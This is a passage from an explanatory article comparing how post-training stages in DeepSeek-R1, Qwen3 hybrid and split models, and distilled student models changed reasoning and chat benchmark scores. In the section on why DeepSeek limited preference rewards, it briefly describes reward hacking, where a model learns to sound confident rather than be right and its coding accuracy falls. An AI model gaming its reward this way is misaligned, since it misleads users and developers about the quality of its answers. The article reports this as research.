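| ArenaHard | 53.6 | 77.0 | 73.2 | 75.6 | 92.3 |

**Dev1** came from supervised fine-tuning on a few thousand readable chains of thought, a step DeepSeek calls a cold start. R1-Zero wrote several solutions to each problem, and DeepSeek kept those with a correct answer and a readable format. DeepSeek-V3 then tidied them and translated the reasoning into the language of the question. DeepSeek wanted the model to begin by working out what the question meant and to use "I", where R1-Zero tended to write "we" or avoid the first person. Guo and colleagues say users find this style more engaging, but warn that it may also lead them to trust the model too much.

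The cold start doubled the AlpacaEval score and raised IF-Eval by 25 points, but mathematics and science scores fell. Dev1 scored 19 points below R1-Zero on the AIME, 30 below on CNMO and 10 below on GPQA Diamond. *DeepSeek-R1* attributes the loss to the small size of the cold-start dataset.

DeepSeek made Dev1 by fine-tuning the base model, not R1-Zero, so these drops don't measure what R1-Zero lost by being made readable. The base model scored 15.6% on the AIME when R1-Zero's training began, and the few thousand readable examples appear to have raised its score to 59.0%. The 19-point drop is the difference between a model that had a long run of reinforcement learning and one that had none. The programming results also suggest that readable reasoning is not inherently worse. LiveCodeBench rose by 7.5 points at the same step, and the share of its hard problems that the model solved went from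 17% to 23%.

**Dev2** is Dev1 after reinforcement learning on checkable answers, with an extra reward for staying in one language. It recovered most of the points Dev1 had lost. Its AIME score rose by 15 points and its CNMO score by 16, and it now solved 30% of the hard LiveCodeBench problems. Guo and colleagues attribute the gains to the reinforcement learning and note that it had little effect on benchmarks of user preference. AlpacaEval rose by about 6 points, while ArenaHard fell by about 4. Dev2 still scored below R1-Zero on AIME, CNMO and GPQA Diamond.

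The first version of the paper was more positive about the cold start. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs how research projects developed, quotes that version's claim that DeepSeek could "observe better performance against DeepSeek-R1-Zero" with cold-start data. Dev2 is the fairest test of the claim because it had the cold start and then reinforcement learning, but none of the later data. Its 74.0% on the AIME beats the first version's figure for R1-Zero but not the revised figure. On the revised figures, the claim holds for programming but not for the AIME, CNMO or GPQA Diamond.

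**Dev3** is the base model fine-tuned on the 800,000 examples described earlier. DeepSeek used Dev2 to generate the reasoning examples, then discarded those with wrong answers and those whose chains of thought contained mixed languages, long paragraphs or blocks of code. About 395,000 of the examples were in mathematics, 211,000 in programming, 178,000 in general tasks, and 10,000 each in science and logic.

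Dev3 had no reinforcement learning of its own, yet it scored 78.1% on the AIME, 4 points above Dev2, the model it was imitating. That difference is little more than one question, but the CNMO score rose by a similar amount. Dev3 had learned only from solutions that reached the right answer, which would explain the slight improvement. Its Aider-Polyglot score rose more, from 25.6% to 44.8%, and Guo and colleagues attribute this to the general writing and software engineering examples.

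Some of the general examples also included a chain of thought written by DeepSeek-V3. Guo and colleagues found that these examples helped the model interpret requests more precisely, because the reasoning spelled out what the user wanted and any constraints on format.

**R1** is Dev3 after a second round of reinforcement learning, on a mixture of reasoning problems and general requests. This round did the most to turn the model into a chat product, raising AlpacaEval by 25 points and ArenaHard by 17. No reasoning score in the table fell, and the Codeforces rating rose by 283. If chat training always weakened reasoning, the loss should have been most visible here, but the additional training on reasoning problems could have hidden it.

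### The price of staying in one language

The language-consistency reward was DeepSeek's most direct attempt to make reasoning readable during reinforcement learning. Its formula is simple:

language reward = words in the target language ÷ all words in the chain of thought

If the question is in English and a 5,000-word chain of thought contains 500 words of Chinese, the language consistency reward is 0.9. DeepSeek added this to the correctness reward, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A right answer with this much mixing therefore earns 1.9, compared with 1 for a wrong answer written entirely in English.

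The language reward has more influence than these numbers suggest, because the algorithm scores each answer relative to its group. Suppose all 16 answers to an easy question are correct, eight of them entirely in English and eight 90% in English. With only the correctness reward, as in R1-Zero, this group would have no effect on training. With the language reward added, the group's average is 1.95 and its standard deviation is 0.05, so the consistent answers get a value of +1 and the mixed ones −1. The model learns from this group only to stop mixing languages. On a harder question with both right and wrong answers, the difference in correctness dominates. The model should therefore learn to use a single language largely from questions it can already solve, which may be one reason why the measured drop in performance was small.

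To measure the language reward's effect on performance, DeepSeek used reinforcement learning to train DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a small model distilled from R1, with and without the reward. The model mixed languages more and more as training went on without the reward. Adding it kept language consistency stable, with "comparable" mathematics scores and a "slight degradation" on the coding benchmark.

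*DeepSeek-R1* does not quantify either effect. *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), the supplement to the *Nature* paper, plots the scores over 5,000 steps. The LiveCodeBench graph spans 38% to 50%, so the coding loss must have been smaller than 12 points, and "slight" suggests that it was much smaller. The AIME graph spans 17.5 points, so there could be a modest difference in mathematics that would be hard to detect with only 30 questions.

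This is the clearest evidence in the R1 case, because both runs used the same model and differed only in the reward. But the test was mild, because the model had already learned from readable examples. The language-consistency graph runs from 86% to 100%, so even without the reward the model wrote most of its reasoning in the intended language. The experiment therefore measured how much keeping the model readable lowered its scores. The drop could be larger if R1-Zero were made readable, or if the same reward were used on a model with 671 billion parameters.

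An early commentary, *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025), interprets the language reward as trading benchmark performance for readability, and asks whether a model could avoid this trade by reasoning in any language and translating the result. In a separate experiment on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, *Think Natively* (2025) found that removing such a reward raised accuracy, but the model then answered every question in English.

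### Why DeepSeek limited the preference rewards

DeepSeek used the general requests and the preference rewards only in the last 400 of the second round's 1,700 steps, to give the model little time to exploit the reward model's flaws, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, if a reward model slightly overrates replies that sound confident, training toward its scores at first mostly improves the replies, since better ones usually score higher. Once the easy improvements run out, the model can raise its score more by sounding confident than by being right.

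In a 700-step run with DeepSeek's helpfulness reward model, the reward rose while accuracy on Codeforces problems fell. DeepSeek gives no exact figure, but the supplement plots accuracy on a scale from 28% to 36%, so the drop was at most about 8 points. A loss of several points would be substantial for a model that initially solved only about a third of the problems.

This experiment shows how chat training can directly weaken reasoning. The model got worse at programming because the reward stopped tracking the quality of its answers. This did not require a smaller model, less thinking time, or a reward designed to worsen programming. The damage also grew with the length of training, so two developers with the same base model and preference data could lose very different amounts of reasoning ability.

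The round that included those 400 steps produced larger gains on AlpacaEval and ArenaHard than any other stage after the cold start, so a short run seems to have given DeepSeek most of what it wanted. DeepSeek also kept reinforcement learning to a few hundred steps for tasks without a reliable reward, such as writing, and relied on supervised examples for them.

The stage table can't show whether the 400 steps with preference rewards reduced the model's reasoning ability. DeepSeek published scores for Dev3, before the round, and for R1, after it, but none for step 1,300, when those rewards began. The model might have reached 82% on the AIME by then and lost 2 points afterward, or it might just as well have improved throughout.

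### The cost of readability in the finished model

Training for readability appears to have lowered mathematics scores at the cold start, when a model trained on a few thousand tidy examples scored far below R1-Zero, the research version. The finished chat version, R1, is readable and scored at least as high as R1-Zero on most reasoning benchmarks in the table. It scored 79.8% on the AIME, slightly above R1-Zero, and led by 16 points on LiveCodeBench and 585 rating points on Codeforces.

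The AIME result is best treated as a tie. The 1.9-point lead averages about half a question out of 30, and with majority voting over 64 attempts, R1 and R1-Zero both score 86.7%, or 26 questions.

These scores don't establish that making the model readable left its reasoning unharmed, because R1 also received more data and training than R1-Zero. It was trained on hundreds of thousands of filtered examples that R1-Zero was not trained on, and it benefited from two rounds of reinforcement learning, the first indirectly, through examples generated by Dev2. If readability lowered the AIME score by 5 points and the additional data and training raised it by 7, the table would look the same. To measure the effect of readability, we would have to compare R1 with an unreadable model that had received the same data and training.

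The objection holds for the data, but less clearly for the training. R1-Zero took 101,000 GPU-hours (one processor running for one hour), while R1 took 41,000, plus 5,000 to create the fine-tuning data. R1 used less than half as much computing time as the model it matched, but it didn't have to learn to reason from scratch. Its cold-start examples came from R1-Zero's solutions, and the model trained on them wrote most of the later examples. Some of R1-Zero's 101,000 hours should therefore also count toward R1's total.

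Two benchmarks suggest that R1 lost some of R1-Zero's reasoning ability. On CNMO 2024, R1-Zero scored 88.1% and R1 scored 78.8%. On GPQA Diamond, R1-Zero led by 4.3 points, which Guo and colleagues mark as statistically significant. Both gaps appeared at the cold start and never fully closed, despite the later training data. Memorization is unlikely to explain R1-Zero's high CNMO score, because the base model's training data ended in July 2024, before the contest took place.

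These losses are as hard to attribute to readability as the gains are. R1-Zero had the longer run of reinforcement learning, which may matter most on difficult mathematics. Science made up only about 1% of R1's fine-tuning examples, which could explain the weak recovery on GPQA Diamond. R1 may also have learned to reason more briefly than R1-Zero, so its lower scores could partly reflect less test-time compute rather than lost ability. DeepSeek reports that R1 used an average of 8,793 thinking tokens on a set of contest problems from 2024, but the stage table doesn't include reasoning lengths to compare.

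The missing experiment would repeat the R1 pipeline with the same problems and the same number of steps, but leave R1-Zero's chains unedited, keep the correct ones that mix languages, and drop the language reward. If that model beat R1 on CNMO and GPQA Diamond, the difference would show how much the changes made for readability lowered R1's scores. The 7-billion-parameter ablation tests only the language reward, not the human-style rewriting or the filtering, which changed much more about how the model reasons. Guo and colleagues acknowledge that R1-Zero's raw reasoning may have potential beyond what people would think to teach it.

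## Qwen3: one model for reasoning and chat, then two

In April 2025 Alibaba's Qwen team released Qwen3, a family of hybrid models. Each model can either reason at length before answering or answer at once, using the same weights for both. Three months later the team dropped this design and began releasing separate reasoning and chat models.

The Qwen team kept training the same weights from stage to stage and published scores along the way, so a drop between stages in the Qwen3 table means the same model got worse on that benchmark. DeepSeek's results don't allow this comparison because DeepSeek restarted from the base model more than once.

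### The four stages and the mode switch

The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes four post-training stages, which the team used for its two largest models, Qwen3-235B-A22B and Qwen3-32B. The team trained the six smaller models by distillation from larger ones.

**The cold start** taught the base model to write long chains of thought. The team collected problems with checkable answers and discarded those that an older model could solve without reasoning. Another Qwen model, QwQ-32B, wrote candidate solutions, and the team removed any with wrong answers, guesswork, repetition or mixed languages. The team kept this stage short so that it would teach the model to reason without limiting how much the next stage could improve that reasoning.

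**Reasoning reinforcement learning** used the same group-relative algorithm as DeepSeek-R1, on only 3,995 problems. The team chose problems that were absent from the cold-start data and as hard as possible while still learnable. Over 170 steps, the 235B model's score on the 2024 AIME rose from 70.1% to 85.1%.

**Thinking mode fusion** added the ability to answer directly. The team fine-tuned the reasoning model on a mixture of examples with and without chains of thought. The model wrote the examples with chains of thought by solving the cold-start problems again, which was meant to protect its reasoning. The examples without them covered tasks such as programming, mathematics, translation, creative writing and role-play.

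**General reinforcement learning** covered over 20 kinds of task and was meant to improve instruction following, formatting, tool use and the appeal of the replies. Some rewards came from fixed rules, some from a language model that compared the reply with a reference answer, and some from a reward model trained on human preferences.

The chat template controls which mode the model uses. A user can add a flag to a message to turn thinking on or off, and the model should follow the most recent flag. With thinking on, which is the default, the reply starts with a block of reasoning between two markers. With thinking off, the reply still contains both markers, but with nothing between them.

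Developers can turn thinking off more reliably with this empty block than with the flag. A language model continues whatever text it receives, so when the developer's software writes the empty block at the start of the reply, the model skips the place where its reasoning would go and continues with the answer. NVIDIA's *Qwen3 8B Instruct* describes the setting that turns thinking off as a "hard switch". Even with this setting, Qwen3 sometimes reasons inside the answer itself.

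Fusion also let Qwen3 answer from unfinished reasoning, although the team never trained it to do so. Developers can stop the reasoning at a token limit and insert a sentence telling the model to answer now.

### What the last two stages changed

The table shows Qwen3-32B's scores after reasoning reinforcement learning (stage 2), fusion (stage 3) and general reinforcement learning (stage 4). ToolUse is one of Qwen's internal tests. All scores are percentages or on a 100-point scale.

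| Benchmark | Thinking, stage 2 | Thinking, stage 3 | Thinking, stage 4 | Non-thinking, stage 3 | Non-thinking, stage 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 83.8 | 81.9 | 81.4 | 28.5 | 31.0 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 | 68.4 | 67.2 | 65.7 | 31.1 | 31.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 68.8 | 69.0 | 68.4 | 50.4 | 54.6 |
| IFEval | 73.0 | 78.4 | 85.0 | 78.4 | 83.2 |
| ArenaHard | 86.8 | 89.4 | 93.8 | 88.5 | 92.8 |
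| ToolUse | 63.3 | 70.4 | 85.5 | 73.2 | 86.5 |

In thinking mode, the two stages together lowered the AIME score by 2.4 points and the LiveCodeBench score by 2.7, but raised the instruction-following score (IFEval) by 12 and the tool-use score by 22. Another internal test, ThinkFollow, inserts mode flags at random into long conversations and checks whether the model switches correctly. The model scored 88.7 after fusion and 98.9 after general reinforcement learning, so it needed the last stage to switch modes reliably.

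The AIME loss is less than one question out of 30. Qwen averaged 64 attempts per question, so variation between attempts gives the difference a standard error of at most about 1.2 points. The loss on these questions is probably real, though it could be larger or smaller on another year's contest. Scores on both benchmarks also fell at both stages, which would be slightly unlikely if nothing had changed. But the larger 235B model's AIME score did not fall. It was 85.1% after stage 2 and 85.7% in the finished model.

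Yang and colleagues conjecture that training on a broader range of general tasks weakened the model's specialized ability to solve complex problems. They accepted the loss "to enhance the model's overall versatility". An OpenAI employee had said something similar about o3, but the Qwen team published the before and after scores, which show a small loss. This is about as direct an admission of an alignment tax as any developer has made.

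Switching off thinking lowered Qwen3-32B's AIME score about 20 times as much as the last two training stages did. The finished model scored 81.4% with thinking and 31.0% without it, with the same weights. A comparison of Qwen3's headline scores with those of a chat service running it in non-thinking mode would therefore show a very large drop, nearly all of it due to less test-time compute.

### How chat training could interfere with reasoning

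Researchers call it interference when training toward one goal undoes progress toward another. This could have happened in Qwen3 in at least three ways.

The two modes share the same weights, so training one could interfere with the other. Training on short, direct answers makes the model more likely to finish quickly and less likely to stop and check a step. The empty block marks this as behavior for non-thinking mode only, but some of the habit may carry over to thinking mode. Related evidence comes from self-distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a copy of itself that has been shown extra information, such as the correct answer. *Does Self-Distillation Improve Reasoning?* (Adhinarta, Wu et al., 2026) cites several studies in which the copy rarely wrote words like "wait" and "perhaps", and models trained to imitate it became worse at correcting their own mistakes.

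General examples could also leave less room for hard problems. If half of a 100,000-example dataset is translation and role-play, the model gets half as much practice on difficult mathematics as it otherwise would. But less practice alone would only explain why a score stops rising, not why it falls.

A fall in reasoning scores is easier to explain by forgetting. Training on new tasks can overwrite what an older skill depends on, unless that skill is rehearsed along the way. The Qwen team rehearsed reasoning during fusion, but with the cold-start problems rather than the harder ones from stage 2. Its description of stage 4 doesn't list contest mathematics or programming among the target abilities. DeepSeek kept reasoning problems in R1's last round of reinforcement learning, and none of the reasoning scores it reported for that round fell. This fits the forgetting explanation, although the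 two pipelines differ in many other ways.

Yang and colleagues tested none of these explanations. Their table shows when the scores fell, but fusion introduced a second mode, new subjects and more fine-tuning all at once. Running stage 3 with only the thinking examples would have shown whether the non-thinking ones caused the drop. As with R1, the later checkpoints may also have reasoned more briefly, but the team did not publish reasoning lengths for each stage.

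### Controlled experiments on hybrid models

Cao, Zhang and Bloem (2026) come closest to the missing test in *Fusion Training for Mathematical Generalization in Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models on 1,500 olympiad-level problems with long chains of thought, plus 375 to 6,000 grade-school problems with short solutions. Accuracy in thinking mode fell as the number of short solutions rose. Every run used the same number of hard problems, so the drop did not come from less practice on them. The short solutions themselves appear to have caused it, through competition for weights or through forgetting.

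The order of training also affected thinking-mode accuracy. Averaged over all the mixtures, accuracy was highest, at about 21%, when the two kinds of example alternated or the long ones came last. It was lower when the short ones came last, which is the order a developer follows when adding chat skills to a finished reasoning model. These differences are somewhat uncertain, because a score near 21% on 375 test problems has a standard error of about 2 points.

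In *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared a hybrid with two specialists trained from the same 7-billion-parameter base model. Each model saw 80,000 examples. One specialist trained only on reasoning examples, the other only on direct answers, and the hybrid on a 5:4 mixture of the two. In thinking mode the hybrid scored 86.1% on MATH-500, against 86.7% for the reasoning specialist, and 29.3% on the 2024 AIME, against 33.3%. They took this to mean that thinking ability was unaffected. The AIME gap is only about one question, and the hybrid saw roughly 44,000 reasoning examples to the specialist's 80,000, which could explain a small loss without any interference between the two modes.

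The non-thinking mode changed much more. The hybrid's direct answers on MATH-500 were seven times as long as the other specialist's and full of words like "wait". They were also right 77% of the time, compared with 53% for the specialist. Wang and colleagues suggest that long reasoning examples dominate the training and keep the model from learning to be brief. They call this the "Interference Hypothesis" and say they have not tested it. It concerns damage to the chat mode, whereas Qwen reported damage to the reasoning mode.

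They also developed a recipe that teaches reasoning first and then adds the second mode, as Qwen did. With two of three base models, the hybrid matched a reasoning specialist on MATH-500. With the third, Llama 3.1 8B, the hybrid scored 80.5% and the specialist 87.3%, but the hybrid beat the specialist by 12 points on a set of science and mathematics questions from another benchmark, MMLU. How a hybrid compares with a specialist appears to depend considerably on the base model and the test.

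If sharing weights is the problem, giving each mode its own weights should help. *Path-Lock Expert* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), by several of the same researchers, tests this by giving each mode its own copy of the feed-forward layers, which hold much of a model's knowledge. The two modes still share the attention layers, which relate the words of a text to each other. On a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, this raised non-thinking accuracy on the AIME from 35.3% to 44.7% and halved the length of the answers. Thinking mode barely changed, with scores of 60.0% and 61.3% for the two designs. Sharing the feed-forward layers had apparently done little harm to thinking mode, though interference in the attention layers remains possible.

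Measurements inside the models also suggest that thinking mode influences non-thinking mode more than the reverse. In *Thinking Leakage*, Liu and Honavar (2026) trained hybrid models further in non-thinking mode only and compared their internal activations before and after. In Qwen3-8B, the average non-thinking state shifted by as much as 66% of the original distance between the modes, mostly toward the thinking state, which itself moved by about 10%. Reversing the shift in nine improved checkpoints removed between 42% and 79% of the accuracy gains, so much of the improvement had come from bringing back reasoning that non-thinking mode is supposed to skip. But the training was on mathematics, so the result is weak evidence about the translation and role-play that Qwen suspected.

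As for dilution, *Scale or Reason?* (2025) reports that models trained on 75% ordinary instructions followed by 25% reasoning examples kept most of the benefit of training on reasoning alone, except for the smallest models on general multiple-choice questions. So a modest share of reasoning data can be enough, at least when it comes last. In Qwen3 the specialized reasoning training came first, which again makes forgetting a more likely cause than a shortage of hard problems.

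### The split into Thinking and Instruct models

In July 2025 the team replaced the hybrid Qwen3-235B-A22B with two models: Thinking, which always reasons, and Instruct, which answers directly. The team said that, after talking with users, it had decided to train the two separately "so we can get the best quality possible", as quoted by the cloud company Nebius (2025). It split the smaller 30B-A3B model the same way at the end of the month. Willison (2025), in *Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking-2507*, called the change "a reversal from Qwen 3 in April".

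Junyang Lin, the former head of the Qwen team, gave a fuller account in *From 'Reasoning' Thinking to 'Agentic' Thinking* (2026). Lin considers data the hard part of merging the modes. Customers want a chat model to be brief, cheap and strict about formats, while a reasoning model should use more tokens on hard problems and explore alternatives. Without very careful curation, Lin writes, the result is usually "mediocre in both directions", with bloated reasoning and less reliable direct answers. Lin concedes that the team "did not get everything right" when balancing these aims.

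The team also split the models because many customers used Qwen for large batches of simple work, such as labeling or rewriting text, and had little use for a thinking mode. Separate models let the team work on each set of problems without worrying about the other. This is a first-hand account of why the team changed course, but it doesn't include an experiment measuring how much merging had hurt performance.

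On the 2025 AIME, the hybrid 30B-A3B had scored 70.9% in thinking mode, and Qwen reported 85.0% for its Thinking successor. The hybrid design may not explain all of that 14-point difference.

But the models differ in more than the split. Unsloth's *Qwen3 235B A22B Thinking 2507*, a copy of the larger model's documentation, credits three more months of work on the quality and depth of the model's reasoning. Qwen also notes that this version has "an increased thinking length". Longer reasoning alone could raise the scores. Yang and colleagues predicted in the spring that Qwen3 would improve further if it could write more than 32,000 tokens. The April 30B-A3B learned both modes by distillation, so it was never a pure reasoning model that fusion then weakened.

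The size of the improvement is another reason for doubt. Fusion and general reinforcement learning together had lowered Qwen3-32B's AIME score by 2.4 points, about a sixth of the 14-point rise. They had barely changed its score on GPQA Diamond, yet the 235B model's GPQA score rose from 71.1% to 81.1% with the July update. Undoing fusion's damage could hardly produce gains this large. Most of them probably came from better training and longer reasoning, which might have improved a hybrid as well. To find out, Qwen would have had to give a hybrid the same three months of training and the same token limit.

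### Hybrids after the split

The Qwen team kept the modes apart for some time. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), which covers models that also handle images and video, describes separate thinking and non-thinking variants for "distinct application requirements".

Other developers instead combined reasoning and chat in one model. Lin's examples are Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek V3.1. Anthropic presented Claude 3.7 Sonnet as a single model because it saw reasoning as an integrated capability. The *A.X K1 Technical Report* (2026) describes how a hybrid model for English and Korean was trained to address the leakage problem. The training aimed to reduce "mode confusion" so that non-thinking answers would stay concise, and the fine-tuning data contained 4.6 million reasoning examples and 2.9 million direct ones. Liu and Honavar list models from Google DeepMind, Nvidia and the Kimi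 team among the hybrids of 2026.

Qwen has since gone back to offering both modes in one model. A guide by Old Zhang's AI Learning explains how to switch thinking on and off in the Qwen3.5 series. The team was willing to accept the loss measured in Qwen3-32B before, so the return to a single model doesn't prove that the loss has gone away.

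## Distillation: what a cheaper copy keeps and loses

The Qwen team trained its six smaller Qwen3 models to imitate larger ones, and DeepSeek made six small models from R1's training data in a similar way. If a developer announces scores for a large model and then serves a distilled one, the served model will usually score lower even if chat training did no harm. The drop could come from the student's smaller size, from the imitation itself, or from training that only the teacher received.

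Developers distill models mainly to save money and time. DeepSeek's instructions for running R1 are written for 16 data-center GPUs. A model with 7 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up about 7 gigabytes and fits on a good laptop. Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* adds that companies can run small models on their own machines for privacy and update them more easily.

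Distilling R1 into a smaller model saves less computation than the parameter counts suggest. R1 uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, while the 32- and 70-billion-parameter students use all of theirs. The 32-billion-parameter student therefore needs almost as much computation per token as R1 and saves mostly memory. The 70-billion-parameter student needs nearly twice as much computation as R1.

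### Imitating finished answers

In the simpler method, the teacher answers a large set of questions, chain of thought included, and the developer discards the wrong answers. The student then goes through each remaining answer token by token. At every position it sees the question and the teacher's text so far, and training raises the probability it gives to the token the teacher wrote next. The quantity to minimize is the cross-entropy:

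loss = −Σ log p_student(teacher's next token, given the question and the teacher's text so far)

A token the student assigned a 50% probability adds 0.69 to the loss, and one it assigned 1% adds 4.6. The student therefore changes most where it assigned the lowest probability to the teacher's text. This is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on examples written by a model.

Training only on the teacher's text has a weakness, because the student has to continue its own text when it is tested. Suppose a problem requires 17 × 24, which is 408, and the student writes 398. If the teacher never makes that mistake, no training example shows how to detect it or what to do next, so the student is likely to carry the error through to the end.

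Even rare errors add up over a long chain of thought. If a student makes an error in 1% of its steps and never recovers, it gets through 200 steps without one only 13% of the time (0.99²⁰⁰). If it learned to catch and fix half of its errors, it would finish with none left uncorrected 37% of the time. Thinking Machines Lab calls this compounding error and considers it most serious for long outputs, which are what reasoning models produce. R1's traces contain false starts and corrections, so its students get some practice at recovering, but from R1's mistakes rather than their own.

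### Grading the student's own attempts

On-policy distillation addresses this by having the student write the text. The student attempts a question, and the teacher reads the attempt and computes the probability that it would have given to each token at that point. The student is then trained to avoid tokens that it found much more likely than the teacher did:

penalty for a token = log p_student(token) − log p_teacher(token)

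The average penalty over text the student generates is the reverse KL divergence, which is zero when the two models assign the same probabilities. If the student gave "398" a 40% probability and the teacher gave it 0.1%, the penalty is log(400), or about 6. Later steps that follow correctly from 398 get little or no penalty. But if the teacher, given the text containing the error, would probably have generated "wait", the student is penalized for carrying on, and so is trained to recover from its own mistake.

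In a real example from Thinking Machines Lab, a 4-billion-parameter student model was asked how many ice cubes were left in a hot frying pan. It did the arithmetic without accounting for melting. The teacher model gave the largest penalties to the phrases that began the wrong line of reasoning, and none to the wrong final answer, because that answer followed predictably from the text before it. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers would have given the whole attempt a single score, without showing where it went wrong.

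Training with the reverse KL divergence pushes a student to commit to one of the teacher's likely continuations rather than cover all of them. Jin, Min and colleagues found in *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* that this makes the student's outputs less diverse, and that the training signal becomes unstable where the teacher is uncertain. A student with less varied answers may gain less from majority voting.

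### The models distilled from DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek used the simpler method. It fine-tuned each student for two or three passes over the same 800,000 examples, with no reinforcement learning afterward. Four students started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models and two from Meta's Llama models.

Although these models carry R1's name, their reasoning examples were generated by Dev2, an intermediate checkpoint. Dev3 is the full-size model trained on the same examples, so the table includes both Dev3 and R1. The scores come from *DeepSeek-R1*.

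| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench | Codeforces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5B | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 | 954 |
| Qwen 7B | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 | 1189 |
| Llama 8B | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 | 39.6 | 1205 |
| Qwen 14B | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 | 1481 |
| Qwen 32B | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 | 1691 |
| Llama 70B | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 | 57.5 | 1633 |
| Dev3 (671B) | 78.1 | 95.4 | 71.2 | 64.6 | 1746 |
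| R1 (671B) | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 | 2029 |

Dev3 and the students had the same examples and the same kind of training, so the differences between them come from the models they started from, including their size. R1 had one more round of reinforcement learning. On Codeforces, the 32B student trails R1 by 338 rating points but Dev3 by only 55, so most of the gap with R1 comes from that extra round, which a small model could also have had. On GPQA Diamond, the student trails R1 by 9.4 points and Dev3 by 9.1, so nearly all of the gap was there before the last round.

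Small students lose more on science questions than on familiar kinds of mathematics. The 7B student keeps 95% of R1's score on MATH-500. On GPQA Diamond, where guessing would score 25%, its score is about halfway between guessing and R1's, and the 1.5B student does little better than guessing. A plausible reason is that these questions depend on facts, and a small model can't store as many, however well it imitates the reasoning.

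On the AIME, the small students lose reliability more than the ability to find the answer. With majority voting over 64 attempts, the 7B student scores 83.3%, compared with 86.7% for R1, a difference of one question. But 64 attempts by a 7B model take about 12 times as much computation as one attempt of the same length by R1, so voting would use more computation than the smaller model saves.

The students lost even more as chat models. In figures published by the Qwen team, the 32B student scored 60.8% on ArenaHard, which tests open-ended replies, while R1 scored 92.3%. Dev3 had scored 75.6%, so R1's gain from the last round of reinforcement learning was roughly half the size of its lead over the student. This student kept most of the teacher's reasoning and much less of its chat skills, the opposite of what we would expect if chat training were the main reason that cheap models score lower.

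### Distillation compared with reinforcement learning

DeepSeek also tested whether a small model could learn to reason without a teacher. It took Qwen2.5-32B, the model behind its 32B student, and gave it more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science problems. As *DeepSeek-R1* reports, the distilled version did better on every benchmark:

| Training of Qwen2.5-32B | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
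|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Distillation | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

DeepSeek had even less success with reinforcement learning on its own smaller models, which had 7 and 16 billion parameters. As their answers grew longer, the models began to repeat themselves, and their AIME scores did not improve meaningfully. Reinforcement learning can only reward what a model already produces, and a small model may rarely produce good reasoning by itself. The teacher's traces give it examples of such reasoning from the start.

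In a similar comparison, the Qwen team applied reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation to the same 8B checkpoint, which had already been trained on finished answers and scored 55.0% on the 2024 AIME. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% and took 17,920 GPU-hours. On-policy distillation raised it to 74.4% in 1,800 GPU-hours, about a tenth as many. It also scored slightly higher on GPQA Diamond, with 63.3% against 61.3%.

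Thinking Machines Lab reproduced the savings with its own set-up. It first fine-tuned Qwen3-8B-Base on 400,000 finished answers, reaching an AIME score of 60%. On-policy distillation then raised the score to 70% with about 77,000 prompts. The lab extrapolated that fine-tuning alone would have needed about two million prompts and 9 to 30 times as much computation to reach 70%, depending on whether one counts the computation the teacher uses to write the answers. None of these figures include training the teacher, which required reinforcement learning, so the savings assume that a developer already has a strong model.

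A distilled model can therefore score below its teacher without distillation having made it worse. The 32B student scores 7 points below R1 on the AIME but 26 points above the same base model trained with reinforcement learning alone. A developer that can only afford to serve a 32B model has to choose between the two 32B versions, and distillation produces the better one.

Distillation doesn't always produce the best model of a given size, though. Qwen3-32B, which the Qwen team trained with reinforcement learning, scored 81.4% on the same contest, 9 points above DeepSeek's student. It had a newer base model, and its training began with solutions written by another reasoning model, so the two methods are less separate in practice than in these experiments. A distilled model can also outscore the original teacher. Thinking Machines Lab cites a score of 86% for DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, which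 DeepSeek distilled from a later version of R1. That is 6 points above the first R1, which has about 80 times as many parameters.

### Better teachers that don't help

A teacher with higher scores can fail to improve a student, or even make it worse. Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) tried different teachers on the same students in *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*. When DeepSeek's 7B distilled model taught the 1.5B one, the student improved only a little. When the teacher was the same 7B model after further reinforcement learning, the student improved much more and closed a larger share of the gap between its score and the teacher's.

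The first teacher and its student had trained on the same 800,000 examples. Li and colleagues argue that the teacher's higher score reflected a better fit to that data, not knowledge the student lacked. If so, a teacher's score matters less than whether it has learned something the student hasn't.

Their most striking experiment used a 1.5B student that had already improved greatly through reinforcement learning. The 7B distilled model scored slightly higher than this student, but on-policy distillation from it lowered the student's score to roughly what it had been before the reinforcement learning. The score fell to about the same level when the teacher was the student's own earlier, much weaker checkpoint. In both cases the student lost its new way of reasoning and returned to the one the teachers shared. The 7B model's higher benchmark score did not predict this decline.

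Distillation can also work less well when the teacher and student differ in style. Li and colleagues gave a 1.7B base model two 4B teachers with broadly similar scores. One was a base model trained only with reinforcement learning, and the other was Qwen3-4B in non-thinking mode. The student learned more from the first, whose most likely next tokens overlapped more with its own. With the second teacher, the overlap caught up later in training, but the student's scores did not. Fine-tuning the student on the teacher's finished answers before on-policy distillation helped in such cases. The Qwen team trained its small models in that order.

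Long answers remain a problem. Li and colleagues found that the teacher's token-by-token grading became less reliable further into an attempt, and that training instability began in the later tokens. Qwen3's results show that the method works on contest problems, but it may work less well on much longer tasks.

### Scores on a newer contest

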